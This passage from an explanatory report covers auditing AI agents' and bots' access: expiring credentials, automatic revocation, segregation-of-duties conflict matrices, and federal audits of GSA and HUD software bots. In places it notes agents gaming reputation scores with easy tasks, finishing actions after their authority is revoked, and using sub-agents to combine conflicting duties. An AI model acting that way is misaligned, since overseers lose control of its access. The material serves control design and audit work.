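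The main drawback is the number of reviews. A company with 40 agents that each change weekly would go from 80 reviews a year to 2,080, and reviewers who rubber-stamp access twice a year are unlikely to be more careful every week. The company would have to decide which changes are significant enough to review. Adding a payment tool clearly is and fixing a spelling mistake in the prompt probably isn't, but many changes fall in between, and the engineers who classify them will be tempted to call them minor.

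A change trigger also misses access that becomes excessive while the system stays the same. Suppose the agent has permission to pay a building contractor, and the building is finished in May. In June the agent no longer needs the permission, but its model, prompt and tools haven't changed, so no review is triggered. A calendar review could catch this.

### Letting access expire

The company could instead make every permission end unless someone renews it. *Intent-Aware Authorization for Zero Trust CI/CD* (2025) proposes this for the automated pipelines that build and release software, using credentials that last 5 to 15 minutes. The system can't easily cancel a credential once issued, so it ends access by refusing to issue the next one. If a 15-minute credential stops being justified at a random moment, it remains valid for another seven and a half minutes on average, compared with 91 days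 under the half-yearly review. Expiring credentials would also work for an agent that exists for an hour.

But short-lived credentials remove excess access only if every renewal includes a real check. If a program issues a new credential whenever the agent requests one, the agent effectively has permanent access. Renewing a credential every 15 minutes means 96 renewals a day, which is too many for a person to check. A program has to check them instead, and it needs evidence that the access is still justified, such as an open task or an unpaid invoice. The card standard's guidance also suggests just-in-time access for privileged accounts.

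Expiring permissions can also stop work, and people may work around them. *How users bypass access control* examined the authorization problems that 118 people at a multinational company experienced and what they said they did about them. At the invoice company, an engineer whose agent stops at 2 a.m. on the last day of the month might give it a permanent key to prevent another stoppage. The auditor would then have to look for a permission outside the system she is reviewing.

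### Revoking access automatically

Another approach is to end access as soon as an agent's behaviour looks wrong. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a proposal from Google DeepMind, includes this in a plan for managing permissions from grant to removal. For routine, easily reversed tasks, an agent could hold standing permissions based on its credentials or its record. For high-stakes tasks, it would get just-in-time access, with a person's approval where appropriate. The proposal also limits which permissions an agent may pass to others. If an agent were good at its own work but bad at judging whether another agent is trustworthy, an outside verifier would have to approve the transfer.

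An agent would keep its access only while it remained sufficiently trusted. If its reputation score fell suddenly, or monitoring flagged suspicious behaviour, the system would immediately cancel its active credentials and those of agents further down the chain. This could stop a misbehaving agent within seconds, whereas a scheduled review would find it months later.

Tomašev and colleagues present a design but don't test it. They acknowledge that someone could give an agent valid work and then falsely report that it failed, which could lower its reputation score and get its access cancelled. They also note that an agent could raise its score by accepting only easy tasks. False alarms would be a problem even without an attacker. If the monitor wrongly flagged one invoice in a thousand, the invoice company's agent would lose its access about ten times a month. Managers who got tired of this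 would probably make the monitor less sensitive.

Cancelling a permission may also come too late to stop an action already under way. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) describes experiments in which agents often completed actions after losing the authority for them, unless the system rechecked that authority at execution.

Expiry and automatic revocation both move the decision from a reviewer to a set of rules. Tomašev and colleagues want companies to write these rules as program code, so that auditors can inspect them, compare versions and in some cases prove mathematically what they allow. ISACA's *Rethinking User Access Certifications* argues that periodic certification adds less value as companies automate the granting and removal of access, and may eventually cost more than it is worth. For agents, that would be a reason to spend less time reviewing individual permissions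 and more time reviewing the rules that grant them. The invoice company might have 20 such rules and change them a few times a year, which is slow enough for scheduled reviews to keep up. But a mistake in one rule could give the same excess permission to every agent the company runs.

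## How does segregation of duties work, and how are conflicts found?

Accountants usually divide a sensitive process into four functions: authorizing a transaction, having custody of the money or goods, recording what happened, and reconciling the records with what is actually there. At the invoice company, raising a purchase order is authorization, releasing a payment is custody, and entering an invoice is recording. None of the five duties is reconciliation, so a sixth person should compare the cash records with the bank statement each month.

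The split makes fraud harder because a thief needs help. An employee who replaces a supplier's bank details with her own must either hope that the colleague releasing the payment doesn't phone the supplier to check, or recruit him and risk being reported. Simon and Zurko (1997), in *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments*, describe this higher risk of exposure as the purpose of the rule. Ferraiolo (2001), in a proposed NIST standard for role-based access control, adds that companies can make collusion less likely by giving the steps to people with different skills or divergent interests.

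Splitting the work also catches honest mistakes. If a clerk mistypes 1 percent of 10,000 invoices a month and the next person notices four out of five errors, the number of wrong payments falls from 100 a month to 20. But the second person has to check the original invoice. If they assume the clerk was careful, all 100 errors go through with two people's approval.

### How computer scientists defined the rule

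Besides least privilege, Saltzer and Schroeder list the principle of "separation of privilege", which they credit to a 1973 observation by Roger Needham. A lock that needs two keys is safer than a lock that needs one, because different people, organizations or programs can hold the keys, and no single careless or dishonest keyholder can open it. Banks use two-key locks for safe-deposit boxes.

Banks have also used segregation of duties for payment messages. Nash and Poland, in *Some Conundrums Concerning Separation of Duty* (1990), describe a handheld device that produced a code proving a payment instruction was genuine. A clerk typed in the details, but the device produced the code only after one officer from a "Green" team and one from a "Yellow" team had approved them. Several thousand of these devices were in use. The clerk didn't have to log in, because the officers were responsible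 for checking the clerk's work.

In 1987, Clark and Wilson applied the idea to whole business processes. They started from the problem that a computer usually can't check whether its records match the real world. It may show 200 chairs in the warehouse, but it can't count them. As Nash and Poland summarize the proposal, a company should divide each operation into parts and have a different person perform each one. It would then take several people to support a false record.

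Clark and Wilson wanted the system to keep a list of permitted combinations, each naming a user, a program and the data the program may touch for that user, and to refuse everything else. They also proposed that anyone who certifies a program as correct should not be able to run it. The system would enforce even a badly designed list, and Simon and Zurko point out that an administrator had to work out by hand which combinations kept the duties apart.

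The rule is more explicit in systems that grant access by role. Ferraiolo defines a constraint as a set of conflicting roles, rs, and a number n of at least 2. No user may hold n or more roles from the set. If U(r) is the set of users who hold role r, then for every group of roles t ⊆ rs with |t| ≥ n,

⋂ U(r) over all r in t = ∅.

No user may hold n or more roles from the set. In Ferraiolo's example, a purchasing function has four roles, and no user may hold three of them. Inherited roles also count, so a supervisor whose role includes everything a billing clerk can do has all the clerk's conflicts too.

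A single limit on all five duties is too crude for the invoice company. With n = 3, an employee could still both create suppliers and release payments, the combination the company fears most. With n = 2, nobody could hold more than one duty, so the company would always need five people. Several small sets work better, each containing two duties that one person must not combine.

Even well-chosen mutually exclusive roles can fail to stop one person from completing a sensitive task alone. *On Mutually-Exclusive Roles and Separation of Duty*, by Li, Tripunitara and Bizri, distinguishes the goal of requiring at least a certain number of people for a sensitive task from mutually exclusive roles, which are one way to enforce it. Suppose an administrator adds the permission "edit supplier" to the payment role. Nobody holds two conflicting roles, so the constraint is satisfied, but everyone in the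 payment role can now redirect a payment. The auditor therefore has to check what each role contains as well as who holds it.

### Should the rule apply always, or only to the same invoice?

Under static separation, an employee who may enter invoices can never approve them. This is the easiest form to audit, because an auditor can check compliance from a list of users and roles alone.

It is also stricter than most offices want. Nash and Poland observe that a purchasing officer with spare time will often help enter a backlog of invoices, and a supervisor may verify a complicated one. But an office never allows the same officer to enter an invoice and then verify it.

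Session-based separation lets a user hold two conflicting roles but not use them at the same time. Ferraiolo's example is a cashier who may also act as a supervisor and approve corrections to a cashier's open drawer. Before becoming the supervisor, she has to drop the cashier role, which forces her to close the drawer. Closing the drawer provides most of the protection. Without a step like that, an employee could create a supplier in the morning, log out, and release a payment to it in the afternoon, and an agent could switch roles in a fraction of a second.

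Nash and Poland prefer a rule that applies to each transaction separately. A user may act on a record if she has permission for that type of action and has performed no other action on the same record. For an invoice, the system stores the name of whoever completed each step and checks those names before allowing the next one. An officer can therefore enter one invoice and verify another.

They also addressed lunch breaks, when the only person available to approve an invoice may be the one who entered it. If the system just blocks the approval, staff will borrow each other's passwords. Their solution is to let a colleague who is allowed to enter invoices repeat the entry and take responsibility for it, so the first person can approve it.

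A rule applied to one record at a time can still miss a fraud that involves two. An employee who changed a supplier's bank details may never have handled invoice 4417, so the system would let her release the payment for it. Simon and Zurko propose a broader rule, based on each user's history, that nobody may perform every step of a business task on the same item or collection of items. To catch this employee, the company would have to treat the supplier record and the payment as one collection and specify that those two steps alone are a conflict.

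### Building a conflict matrix

AC-5, the control on separation of duties in NIST's catalogue, requires an organization to document which duties it needs to separate and to set access permissions that support the separation. Many companies do this with a conflict matrix, a table showing which pairs of duties one party must not hold. The invoice company's might look like this, with an X for each conflict:

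| | Create supplier | Raise order | Record receipt | Enter invoice | Release payment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create supplier | – | X | OK | X | X |
| Raise order | X | – | X | OK | X |
| Record receipt | OK | X | – | X | X |
| Enter invoice | X | OK | X | – | X |
| Release payment | X | X | X | X | – |

Releasing payments conflicts with every other task, because whoever can send the money shouldn't also produce the records that justify the payment. The other conflicts each allow a particular kind of fraud. An employee who can create suppliers and raise orders could buy from a company he secretly owns. If he can create suppliers and enter invoices, he could bill the company for a consultant who doesn't exist. If he can raise orders and record receipts, he could order a laptop, take it home and record that the company received it. If he can record receipts and enter invoices, he could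 help a friendly supplier charge for goods that never arrived.

The three-way match should stop some of these frauds, but companies often pay rent and legal bills without a purchase order, and the match can also fail. Marking the two pairs OK is a judgment about how much risk the company will accept. A person who raises orders and enters invoices still needs somebody else to confirm the delivery and somebody else to pay, but a stricter company might mark those pairs as conflicts too.

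To check an account, the auditor lists its duties and looks up every pair in the matrix. An account with k duties has k(k − 1)/2 pairs. A buyer who can raise orders and enter invoices has one pair, which the matrix allows, so his account has no conflicts.

A warehouse supervisor can create suppliers and record receipts, a combination the matrix also allows. In March she receives permission to enter invoices to cover for a sick colleague. Entering invoices conflicts with both of her existing duties, so two of her three pairs of duties are now conflicts. Whoever approved the request may have considered only the new permission, which is harmless on its own. Ferraiolo's proposal would prevent this by having the system check for conflicts whenever an administrator assigns a role. The agent with all five duties has ten pairs, eight of which are conflicts.

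The auditor has to translate the system's permissions, such as "AP_VND_W2", into duties before she can use the matrix. A database administrator may have none of the five duties listed under his name and still be able to perform all of them. If the translation leaves out his access, the report will miss the conflicts it creates.

A conflict only means that fraud or a hidden error is possible. To find out whether anyone used the conflicting permissions together, the auditor can search the log for invoices that the warehouse supervisor entered for suppliers she had created, and compare them with contracts and delivery notes that the supervisor doesn't control. The company should remove the extra permission even if all the invoices are genuine.

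### What can a small company do instead?

With this matrix, the company needs at least three people. One can create suppliers and record receipts, another can raise orders and enter invoices, and a third can release payments. A firm with an owner and one office manager can't keep the duties apart, so it has to rely on compensating controls.

The owner could receive the bank statement directly from the bank and compare it with the invoices. She could also phone every new supplier, and every supplier whose bank details changed, before the first payment goes out. Some companies make employees take a week or two of holiday while somebody else does their job, because many frauds need constant attention to stay hidden. For an agent, the equivalent might be for staff to process a week of invoices without it and look for discrepancies.

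The best-known figures on such controls come from ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners. It covers 2,402 frauds that people committed against their own employers, in 143 countries and territories. Small organizations, which need compensating controls most, have them least often:

| Control at the defrauded organization | Fewer than 100 employees | 100 or more employees | Median duration of fraud, with and without the control |
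|---|---|---|---|
| Management review | 41% | 79% | 10 and 18 months |
| Surprise audits | 16% | 52% | 8 and 16 months |
| Job rotation or mandatory vacation | 8% | 32% | 8 and 12 months |

Losses were also lower with these controls. *New Report Sheds Light on Recent Fraud Trends*, a summary of the survey by the accounting firm Porte Brown, reports that the median loss was 55 percent lower with management review, 50 percent lower with surprise audits, and 49 percent lower with job rotation and mandatory vacations.

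These comparisons don't show how much a small firm would save by adopting one of the controls. A company that does surprise audits probably has better accountants and several other controls, so the audits may account for only part of the difference. For the same reason, the percentages can't be added or applied one after another.

Compensating controls in a small firm also tend to depend on the owner, and usually nobody checks the owner. ACFE found a median loss of $475,000 in frauds by owners and executives, compared with $50,000 in frauds by ordinary employees. The lack of a check on the owner matters less if she holds all the shares, but it matters a lot to any partners or lenders.

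### Does separating duties reduce fraud?

When ACFE asked the investigators for the main weakness behind each fraud, 33 percent named a lack of internal controls, 19 percent an override of existing controls and 18 percent a lack of management review. These answers suggest that better controls would help, but the survey has no separate category for segregation of duties. Some of the companies without controls presumably let one person do everything, while others had different gaps. The investigators also answered after the fraud, when it is easy to think of a control that would have stopped it.

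The survey's figures on collusion are more relevant here. One person acted alone in 51 percent of the frauds, with a median loss of $55,000. Two people were involved in 18 percent, with a median loss of $125,000, and three or more in 31 percent, with a median loss of $324,000. ACFE suggests that people working together can get around controls more easily, which would explain the larger losses. But large thefts may also need more people, or investigators may look harder for accomplices when more money is missing.

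Frauds with several perpetrators could make up 49 percent of the total even if separating duties works, because it may stop more people acting alone than groups. Suppose there are 100 attempted frauds, 80 by people acting alone and 20 by groups. If separation stops 60 of the solo attempts and none of the group attempts, 40 frauds remain and half of them involve collusion. The share involving collusion has risen from 20 to 50 percent, although the number of such frauds is still 20.

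The survey can't distinguish between these explanations, because it covers only frauds that were discovered and investigated. Each respondent also described the largest case they had handled in the period, so small frauds are probably underrepresented. Measuring the effect of segregation of duties would require data on similar companies with and without it, including those where no fraud occurred.

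Conflict matrices for employees also cannot catch some kinds of collusion. ACFE lists vendors among the accomplices in 29 percent of cases. Among frauds by purchasing staff, 83 percent involved corruption, which includes kickbacks. A buyer who takes a bribe to order overpriced chairs needs only the permission to raise orders. The chairs arrive and the invoice matches the order, so the colleague who releases the payment sees nothing wrong.

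### Conflicts that don't show up in any one account

Checking accounts one at a time works if every party has one account and acts only through it. But an employee with two logins can hold one duty from a forbidden pair in each. Simon and Zurko therefore want companies to separate duties between users, and to group each user's accounts before checking for conflicts.

A less obvious conflict arises when a person acts through software, like the clerk who asks an agent to release a payment. In *Building Bot Boundaries*, Protiviti consultants Struthers-Kennedy and Poulikakos describe a process in which one person should start a transaction and another should review it. A reviewer who can also trigger a bot that starts transactions can do both. The consultants recommend considering the person's and the bot's permissions together.

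At the invoice company, the employee who releases payments might also be able to start the bot that enters invoices. Her account and the bot's each have only one of these duties, so neither has a conflict by itself, but together they have a forbidden pair. The risk depends on what she controls. If she can only start the bot early, she decides when it enters invoices but not which ones. If she can also put a document in the folder it reads, she can have it enter an invoice she wrote herself.

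Permission to change permissions has a similar effect. Saltzer and Schroeder ask whether a user named O'Hara could access a certain file. The answer depends on whether he has access now, whether he can change who has access, whether he can change who is allowed to make that change, and so on. An administrator who can give himself payment rights in a minute should count as having them already.

Several agents can together create a conflict even if none of them has too much access. *Where agentic AI breaks enterprise controls and how to close the gap* (Acciarri and Sullivan, 2026) describes a company with agents on four business platforms. One agent closed sales deals, another recorded the revenue, a third bought outside services to fulfil the contracts, and a fourth updated sales commissions. Each platform's security team had approved access for its own agent. After nine months, an internal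 audit found 87 cases in which the company had paid more in commission than it earned on the deal.

The two authors work for the accounting firm PwC and don't name the company, so the story is better treated as an illustration than as evidence of how often this happens. Even checking all four platforms against a conflict matrix would have missed the problem unless somebody had already listed paying commission and committing the company to costs as a dangerous combination. In its guidance on AC-5, NIST tells organizations to consider all their systems together, because conflicts can span several.

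### Checking everything a party can cause

The remedy is to test everything that a party can do or cause to be done. An auditor could proceed as follows:

1. List every person, bot and agent that takes part in the process, and group together all the accounts each of them can use.
2. For each party p, write down D(p), the duties that its own accounts allow, including any it could grant itself.
3. Draw an arrow from p to q if p can get q to perform its duties by starting it, instructing it, changing its settings or controlling what it reads.
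4. Follow the arrows from p as far as they go, and combine D(p) with the duties of every party they lead to. Call the result R(p).
5. Look up every pair of duties in R(p) in the conflict matrix.

In the third step, an arrow should count only if p can get the action done without the agreement of somebody p doesn't control. Without this condition, nearly everyone in the company would be in conflict, since even a clerk who enters an invoice helps cause a payment. The employee who releases payments can examine the invoice and refuse, so she holds the second key in Saltzer and Schroeder's sense. A bot that enters whatever it finds in a folder does not hold a second key, because it makes no such check.

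Suppose the invoice company replaces its single agent with a directing agent and three sub-agents. The company divides the duties among the sub-agents just as it divides them among the three people in the smallest team the matrix allows. The directing agent takes its instructions from the finance manager, has no access to the accounting system, and only tells the sub-agents what to do.

| Party | Duties in its own account | Conflicts in its own account | Duties it can cause, R(p) | Conflicts in R(p) |
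|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance manager | None of the five | 0 | All five | 8 |
| Directing agent | None | 0 | All five | 8 |
| Sub-agent 1 | Create supplier, record receipt | 0 | The same two | 0 |
| Sub-agent 2 | Raise order, enter invoice | 0 | The same two | 0 |
| Sub-agent 3 | Release payment | 0 | The same one | 0 |

The directing agent has no permissions in the accounting system, but it can have one sub-agent create a supplier and another pay that supplier. The finance manager can do the same with a one-sentence instruction. An auditor who checked only accounts would find no conflicts, and might be especially reassured by the directing agent's lack of permissions. Ferraiolo limited the word "user" to human beings for simplicity, but noted that it could also cover "intelligent autonomous agents". If the company extends the definition by treating each sub-agent as a separate user, it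 formally satisfies the rule but still has all eight conflicts.

Conflicts can also increase without any change in permissions. If an engineer lets sub-agent 2 ask sub-agent 1 for help with missing supplier records, and sub-agent 1 does whatever it is asked, sub-agent 2 can perform four duties, either itself or through sub-agent 1. Four of the six possible pairs of these duties conflict.

The obvious fix is to have a person release the payments. This removes the four conflicts that involve payment, but four remain because the directing agent can still have the other four duties carried out. If employees also take back creating suppliers and recording receipts, the directing agent is left with orders and invoices, a pair that the matrix allows and that would still save the company a lot of typing.

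Alternatively, the company could keep all three sub-agents and require separate approval for some of their actions. If sub-agent 3 can pay only what an employee outside the directing agent's control has approved, the arrow to sub-agent 3 disappears. The approver must be able to see the evidence and refuse. Whether another agent could fill that role depends on how independent it is of the directing agent.

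A computer can run this check in seconds, even for thousands of accounts. Finding the arrows takes much longer, because a normal access report doesn't show who can edit an agent's prompt, start a scheduled job or put a file in a shared folder. The auditor has to collect this information from several systems and the people who run them, and if she misses an arrow, she could miss a conflict.

She can test the map with a finished payment. Acciarri and Sullivan ask whether a company could reconstruct the whole chain behind a transaction an auditor picks at random. For payment 4417, she would trace who created the supplier, raised the order, recorded the receipt, entered the invoice and released the money, and then who or what prompted each step. If the trail leads to a shared mailbox that isn't on her map, she has to add everyone who can write to it and run the check again.

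## What did audits of software bots find?

Software bots are the closest precedent for AI agents that auditors have examined. In 2018 the US government recommended that its agencies use bots for routine office work. Inspectors general, the independent watchdogs inside those agencies, later reviewed several of the resulting programs. Most of the security failings they found concerned the accounts, logs and people around the bots rather than the steps the bots followed.

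### How a bot gets its access

An attended bot runs when an employee starts it, and normally uses that employee's login. An unattended bot runs on a server, usually on a schedule, and has its own account.

At the invoice company, an attended bot might enter 40 invoices while a clerk watches. The accounting system records all 40 under her name. The bot can't do anything she couldn't do herself, and the company has no extra account to review. But an auditor can't tell her work from the bot's in the log, and the list of accounts doesn't show that the bot exists. An unattended bot that starts at 2 a.m. is easier to find because it logs in under its own account, such as "invoice-bot-01".

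*HUD's Robotic Process Automation Program Was Not Efficient or Effective* (2023), an evaluation by the inspector general of the US Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD), describes an attended bot that logged in to a database with a machine ID instead of the credentials of the employee who started it. Anyone checking the database could not readily tell which employee had made a search, and employees could potentially see information that they could not have seen through their own accounts. HUD's guidelines told developers to give attended bots the employee's credentials, but HUD had built this bot before it wrote the guidelines. HUD agreed that developers should avoid using a machine ID this way, but it had not changed the bot by the time of the evaluation.

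### Why business staff could deploy bots themselves

When a company connects two systems, the IT department usually builds an interface between them, and the new code goes through the program change controls. A bot needs no interface because it reads the same screens as an employee and fills in the same fields, so neither system has to change. Eulerich, Gruene and Wood (2024) wrote *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Robotic Process Automation* as guidance for COSO, a group of five accounting and auditing associations that publishes a widely used framework for internal control. They point out that bots are easy to use, cost little and need hardly any integration with existing systems. Employees outside the IT department, known as "citizen developers", can therefore build their own.

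A clerk at the invoice company could build a bot and have it entering invoices within a week. Because the bot doesn't alter the accounting software, nobody has to approve a program change. If it uses her login, she doesn't have to request a new account either. The IT department normally learns about new automation through one of those two requests, and here it would receive neither.

Eulerich, Waddoups, Wagener and Wood studied the consequences by interviewing people who work with bots, including internal and external auditors, chief audit executives and IT specialists. The American Accounting Association's *Summary of Paper* lists five problems they identified. Companies often used a bot as a "Band-Aid" for a bad system instead of repairing it. They could install bots without adequate oversight, which risked unauthorized activity and data breaches. They often underestimated the cost of maintenance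 and security. They found it hard to balance central control with freedom for departments to experiment. Employees who relied on bots could also forget how to do the work by hand.

Interviews like these can identify problems but can't show how common each one is. The loss of knowledge deserves auditors' attention because, if nobody at the invoice company remembers how staff used to enter invoices, nobody can tell an auditor whether the bot still needs its permission to look up contracts.

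### COSO's fourteen requirements

The same four researchers also worked with one Fortune 500 company to develop a set of controls for bots, which they describe in *Development of a Framework of Key Internal Control and Governance Principles* (Eulerich, Waddoups and colleagues, 2024). They then presented the controls to 84 professionals at different organizations, whose feedback in interviews and surveys was favourable. This is reasonable evidence that practitioners outside that company find the controls useful, but it doesn't show that companies using them have fewer errors or frauds.

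The COSO guidance maps the researchers' fourteen requirements, in four areas, onto COSO's general framework:

| Area | What the company should do |
|---|---|
| Deciding to use a bot | Check whether existing software could do the job; check whether an existing bot could; make bots follow existing IT rules; use competent developers who follow policy; identify the bots that matter to internal controls |
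| Access and authorization | Restrict access to a bot's code according to people's jobs; apply password and cybersecurity policies |
| Changes to bots | Keep an accurate inventory of unattended bots; set up a formal process for changes; restrict who can move changes into live use |
| IT operations | Configure and monitor the servers that run bots; manage incidents; log departures from a bot's schedule; keep backups and a recovery plan |

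Restricting access to a bot's code matters because anyone who can rewrite the code can use the bot's permissions. A developer with no access to the accounting system could add a line to the invoice bot that enters an invoice of his own. Eulerich and colleagues therefore want someone other than the people who build and test a change to move it into live use.

The guidance suggests that the inventory record each bot's purpose, location, version and assigned responsibilities, and that the company regularly compare it with the bots that are running. This requirement covers only unattended bots, although a checklist at the end of the guidance asks about all bots. The clerk's homemade bot could easily be left off an inventory limited to unattended bots. To find it, an auditor could look for human accounts that work faster than a person could, such as one that enters 40 invoices in four minutes.

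None of the fourteen requirements deals specifically with retiring a bot. The largest of the federal reviews suggests that this is a serious gap.

### The audit of GSA's bots

The US General Services Administration (GSA) manages buildings and purchasing for the federal government. Its inspector general audited its bots in *GSA Should Strengthen the Security of Its Robotic Process Automation Program* (2024) and found that the agency had not followed its own security policy. GSA should have understood the risks better than most, because it had founded a group that advises the rest of the government on bots, with more than 1,400 members from over 100 departments and agencies. By December 2022 it also had 119 active bots of its own and had decommissioned 24 others.

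The policy required three kinds of monitoring. Baseline monitoring would alert managers if a bot accessed, read, wrote or moved more data than it was supposed to. For example, they might get an alert if a bot that enters 500 invoices a day opened 5,000. GSA never developed the ability to do this. The policy also required each bot's custodians, the employees who run it, to check its activity log for errors every week. According to the program's managers, GSA never gave the custodians access to the logs. Finally, the program had to review each bot's security controls and activities once a year before approving it for continued use, but it did not complete these reviews.

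The auditors then looked at system security plans. Federal agencies write one for each system, describing its protections and all the data that flows in and out. GSA's policy required each plan to list the bots that used the system and identify the data they moved. Where relevant, the plan also had to explain whether a bot used its own credentials or its custodian's, and how its privileges differed from the custodian's. If the bot used a privileged account, the plan had to explain how multi-factor authentication worked.

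The auditors examined 16 plans, and GSA had updated none of them as its policy required. Seven did not mention bots, and ten failed to list and authorize the non-human accounts that bots used. Anyone assessing a system's security from one of those seven plans would not have known that bots were using the system.

The auditors selected the 16 systems by choosing 20 of the 119 active bots and listing every system those bots used. They chose the bots by judgment, not at random, so they warn against projecting the results to all 21 systems that interacted with bots. But at least 16 of the 21 systems, or 76 percent, had plans that did not meet the requirement.

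### What GSA left behind when it retired a bot

When GSA stops using a bot, its custodians and developers no longer need access to it or to the systems and data they could reach because of it. GSA had no process for removing that access. GSA OIG checked all 24 decommissioned bots rather than a sample.

The bots had 56 custodians, and GSA removed access within 14 days for only one. Two custodians kept access for over four months to a bot that had handled personal information, including Social Security numbers. Seven others kept access to a bot with similar data for almost ten months. Eight still had access when the auditors asked about them, and GSA then promptly removed their access. The program's director said GSA had never removed the 13 developers' access to any of the decommissioned bots or their associated systems. Some of those systems contained financial information and sensitive details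 about government purchasing.

The director said that when the program was set up, nobody had considered how to decommission bots. Managers had also requested removals informally, without keeping a proper record. For three custodians, the program could not produce a document confirming that it had removed their access, and other records conflicted with one another.

The usual check for leavers would not have caught any of this, because these employees' access became excessive when the bot was retired, even if they stayed in the same jobs. Personnel departments do not keep lists of retired bots, but an accurate inventory can supply one if it also names the people who received access because of each bot. When the invoice company retires its invoice bot, someone should close the bot's account, delete stored copies of its password, cancel the scheduled job that starts it, and withdraw every permission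 employees received to run or repair it.

GSA OIG reported no case of anyone misusing the leftover access. The failing was that someone could have misused it, as with the three clerks in the earlier example who kept their logins.

### Changing the policy during the audit

The audit began in October 2022, and in February 2023 GSA published a revised policy that no longer required baseline monitoring, weekly log reviews or annual reviews. Managers and staff told the auditors that many of the requirements were unrealistic and should never have been in the policy. When GSA learned that its security plans were deficient, it also changed the requirement to update them to "suggested actions".

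These changes would have made the program look better without making it safer. Before February 2023, GSA had reasonably designed controls but did not carry them out. Afterwards, an auditor who tested only whether the program followed its policy would have found no missing log reviews, because the policy no longer required them. To notice the problem, the auditor would have had to compare the policy with earlier versions and assess whether it was still adequate.

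The managers may have been right about some of the requirements. Weekly log reviews for 119 bots come to 6,188 reviews a year, enough to encourage rubber-stamping. But the work might have been manageable if spread among the custodians, and GSA could not know whether it was realistic because it had never given the custodians the logs. GSA OIG objected mainly that GSA weakened controls as auditors pointed out failings, without first assessing which controls the program needed.

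GSA's chief financial officer and chief information officer agreed with all seven recommendations but did not fully agree with the finding. They said the policy updates ensured that bots operated securely at the start and afterward. The auditors replied that GSA had eliminated requirements instead of taking a comprehensive approach. GSA conceded the point on security plans and promised to restore that requirement.

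GSA also disputed the 14-day deadline, arguing that its access policy requires someone to notify the account managers within 14 days after an account is no longer needed, but sets no such deadline for removing access. The auditors' description of the policy supports this reading, so the figure of 55 late removals out of 56 may overstate how often GSA broke its written rule. Delays of four and ten months are hard to defend under either reading, and so is never removing the developers' access. GSA added that it disables unneeded bots promptly, which reduces the risk but doesn't withdraw employees' access to the systems those bots used.

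GSA's other objection was to the auditors' statement that a bot could erroneously delete or overwrite thousands of records before anyone noticed. GSA replied that its controls made this "technically impossible", and that a bot could not delete or overwrite data unless someone had specifically programmed it to. The auditors said that the statement was background, not a finding, and that they had taken the general risk from a guide by GSA's own advisory group. GSA's argument is reasonable for a bot whose script contains no delete command, but it is weaker for a bot that is supposed to delete a single record and receives the wrong list.

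In June 2023, GSA introduced a process for removing custodians' access within 30 days, but the process did not cover developers and GSA had not written it into the bot policy. GSA OIG lists four of the seven recommendations as open: to assess the bot policy comprehensively, to create oversight that enforces it, and to carry out two reviews of existing security plans. The recommendation on removing access is no longer listed as open. In June 2026, GSA OIG's *Implementation Review of Corrective Action Plan* (2026) found that GSA had taken appropriate action after an earlier audit, which had examined whether GSA could prove its claim that bots saved more than 240,000 working hours a year. The review did not examine the security failings.

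### Bots at two other agencies

HUD OIG found several of the same failings in a much smaller program. HUD reported 14 bots in live use as of March 2022, but the evaluators could confirm only seven when they asked the offices that were supposed to be using them. Of the other seven, two had been abandoned before going into use, three were finished but unused, and two were parts of a process that HUD had already counted. HUD also didn't know that one bot in daily use was running on a system meant only for development and testing.

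Whether an inventory lists too many bots or too few, the error shows that nobody is checking it against the bots actually in use. HUD's records of human access were also inaccurate. Its first list of people with access to the bot system omitted five users' permission to change data. During a demonstration, the evaluators saw a user open an environment that, according to the list, he couldn't access. Another employee had received access to test a bot and still had it more than two years later, although HUD had abandoned the project.

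HUD's bot software could store activity logs centrally, but neither HUD officials nor the contractor who ran the system realized that it wasn't doing so. HUD's policy called for an annual assessment of bots, as GSA's once did, but HUD didn't perform it either. Only two federal employees managed the program, and both had other duties. Lack of money doesn't fully explain these failures, since HUD had reportedly spent at least $489,885 on a bot that would save 100 hours a year by reminding employees to take security training.

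One of HUD's bots reassigned employees' roles in an IT system. HUD OIG discusses it only as an example of poor value, at about $250 for each hour of work saved, but an access auditor would be more interested in its permissions. A bot that can change people's roles has privileged access, and anyone who can alter its code or its list of changes might be able to give themselves a new role.

*Process Automation Benefits Are Not Being Maximized, and Development Processes Need Improvement* (2020), an audit by the Treasury Inspector General for Tax Administration (TIGTA), found that the Internal Revenue Service planned to build its first bot under its standard software development method but did not follow it. Managers later decided that the method was unsuitable for bots, but as of July 2020 they had not put a replacement into effect and had no approved document setting out who was responsible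 for what. The agency tested the bot's output before staff began using it, and the auditors were satisfied that the tests covered the bot's key requirements. The audit mostly covered savings and management and contains little about who had access.

These reviews can't show how often bot programs fail, because they cover only three agencies of one government and private companies rarely publish their internal audits. But GSA and HUD both wrote sensible rules, failed to carry out the checks, and left people with access to bots they no longer used. GSA had 119 active bots and HUD had about seven, so the size of the program probably wasn't the cause.

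### Which of these failings depend on the script?

If an AI agent replaced each bot and nothing else changed, GSA's custodians would still have access after the agent was retired. HUD's logs would still be missing, its inventory would still be wrong, and its database would still record a machine ID instead of an employee's name. These failings would recur because they come from non-human accounts that no one manages properly, regardless of how the software chooses its actions.

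Unapproved deployment would also recur with AI agents, and might get worse. The clerk who built a bot had to work out each step, but she might be able to set up an agent just by connecting it to her mailbox and the accounting system and describing the job in a paragraph.

Other problems do depend on the script. A bot that clicks the third button will click the wrong one if an update moves the buttons. HUD officials reported significant problems when some bots moved into live use, because the live computers were configured differently from those used in development. Building a bot can also take a long time. HUD spent about three years on one that would summarize financial records for an audit, and by the time it was ready, employees had processed the transactions by hand. An agent might find the moved button by itself and could take much less time to set up.

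Because a bot follows fixed steps, it also repeats its mistakes. If the invoice bot reads the European amount "1.250" as 1.25 instead of 1,250, it will misread every amount written that way. At high volume, the damage can be large before anyone notices, which was the danger GSA and its auditors argued about. But once an auditor finds one such invoice, she knows the cause and can search for the others. An agent might misread only a few of these amounts, with no obvious pattern, so she would learn much less from one error about where to look for the rest.

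GSA's failure to build baseline monitoring could have happened with any kind of software, but such monitoring is much easier to design for a bot than for an agent. If a bot's script opens one supplier record for each invoice, 500 invoices should produce 500 lookups, and 600 would need an explanation. An agent might open one record for a simple invoice and 15 for a confusing one. The company could estimate a normal range from past activity, but the range would have to be wide enough to allow for legitimate investigation, so some improper access would fall within it.

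### What a script tells an auditor

The script for the invoice company's bot might contain these instructions:

1. Open the next email in the invoice folder.
2. Copy the supplier number, date and amount from the attached form.
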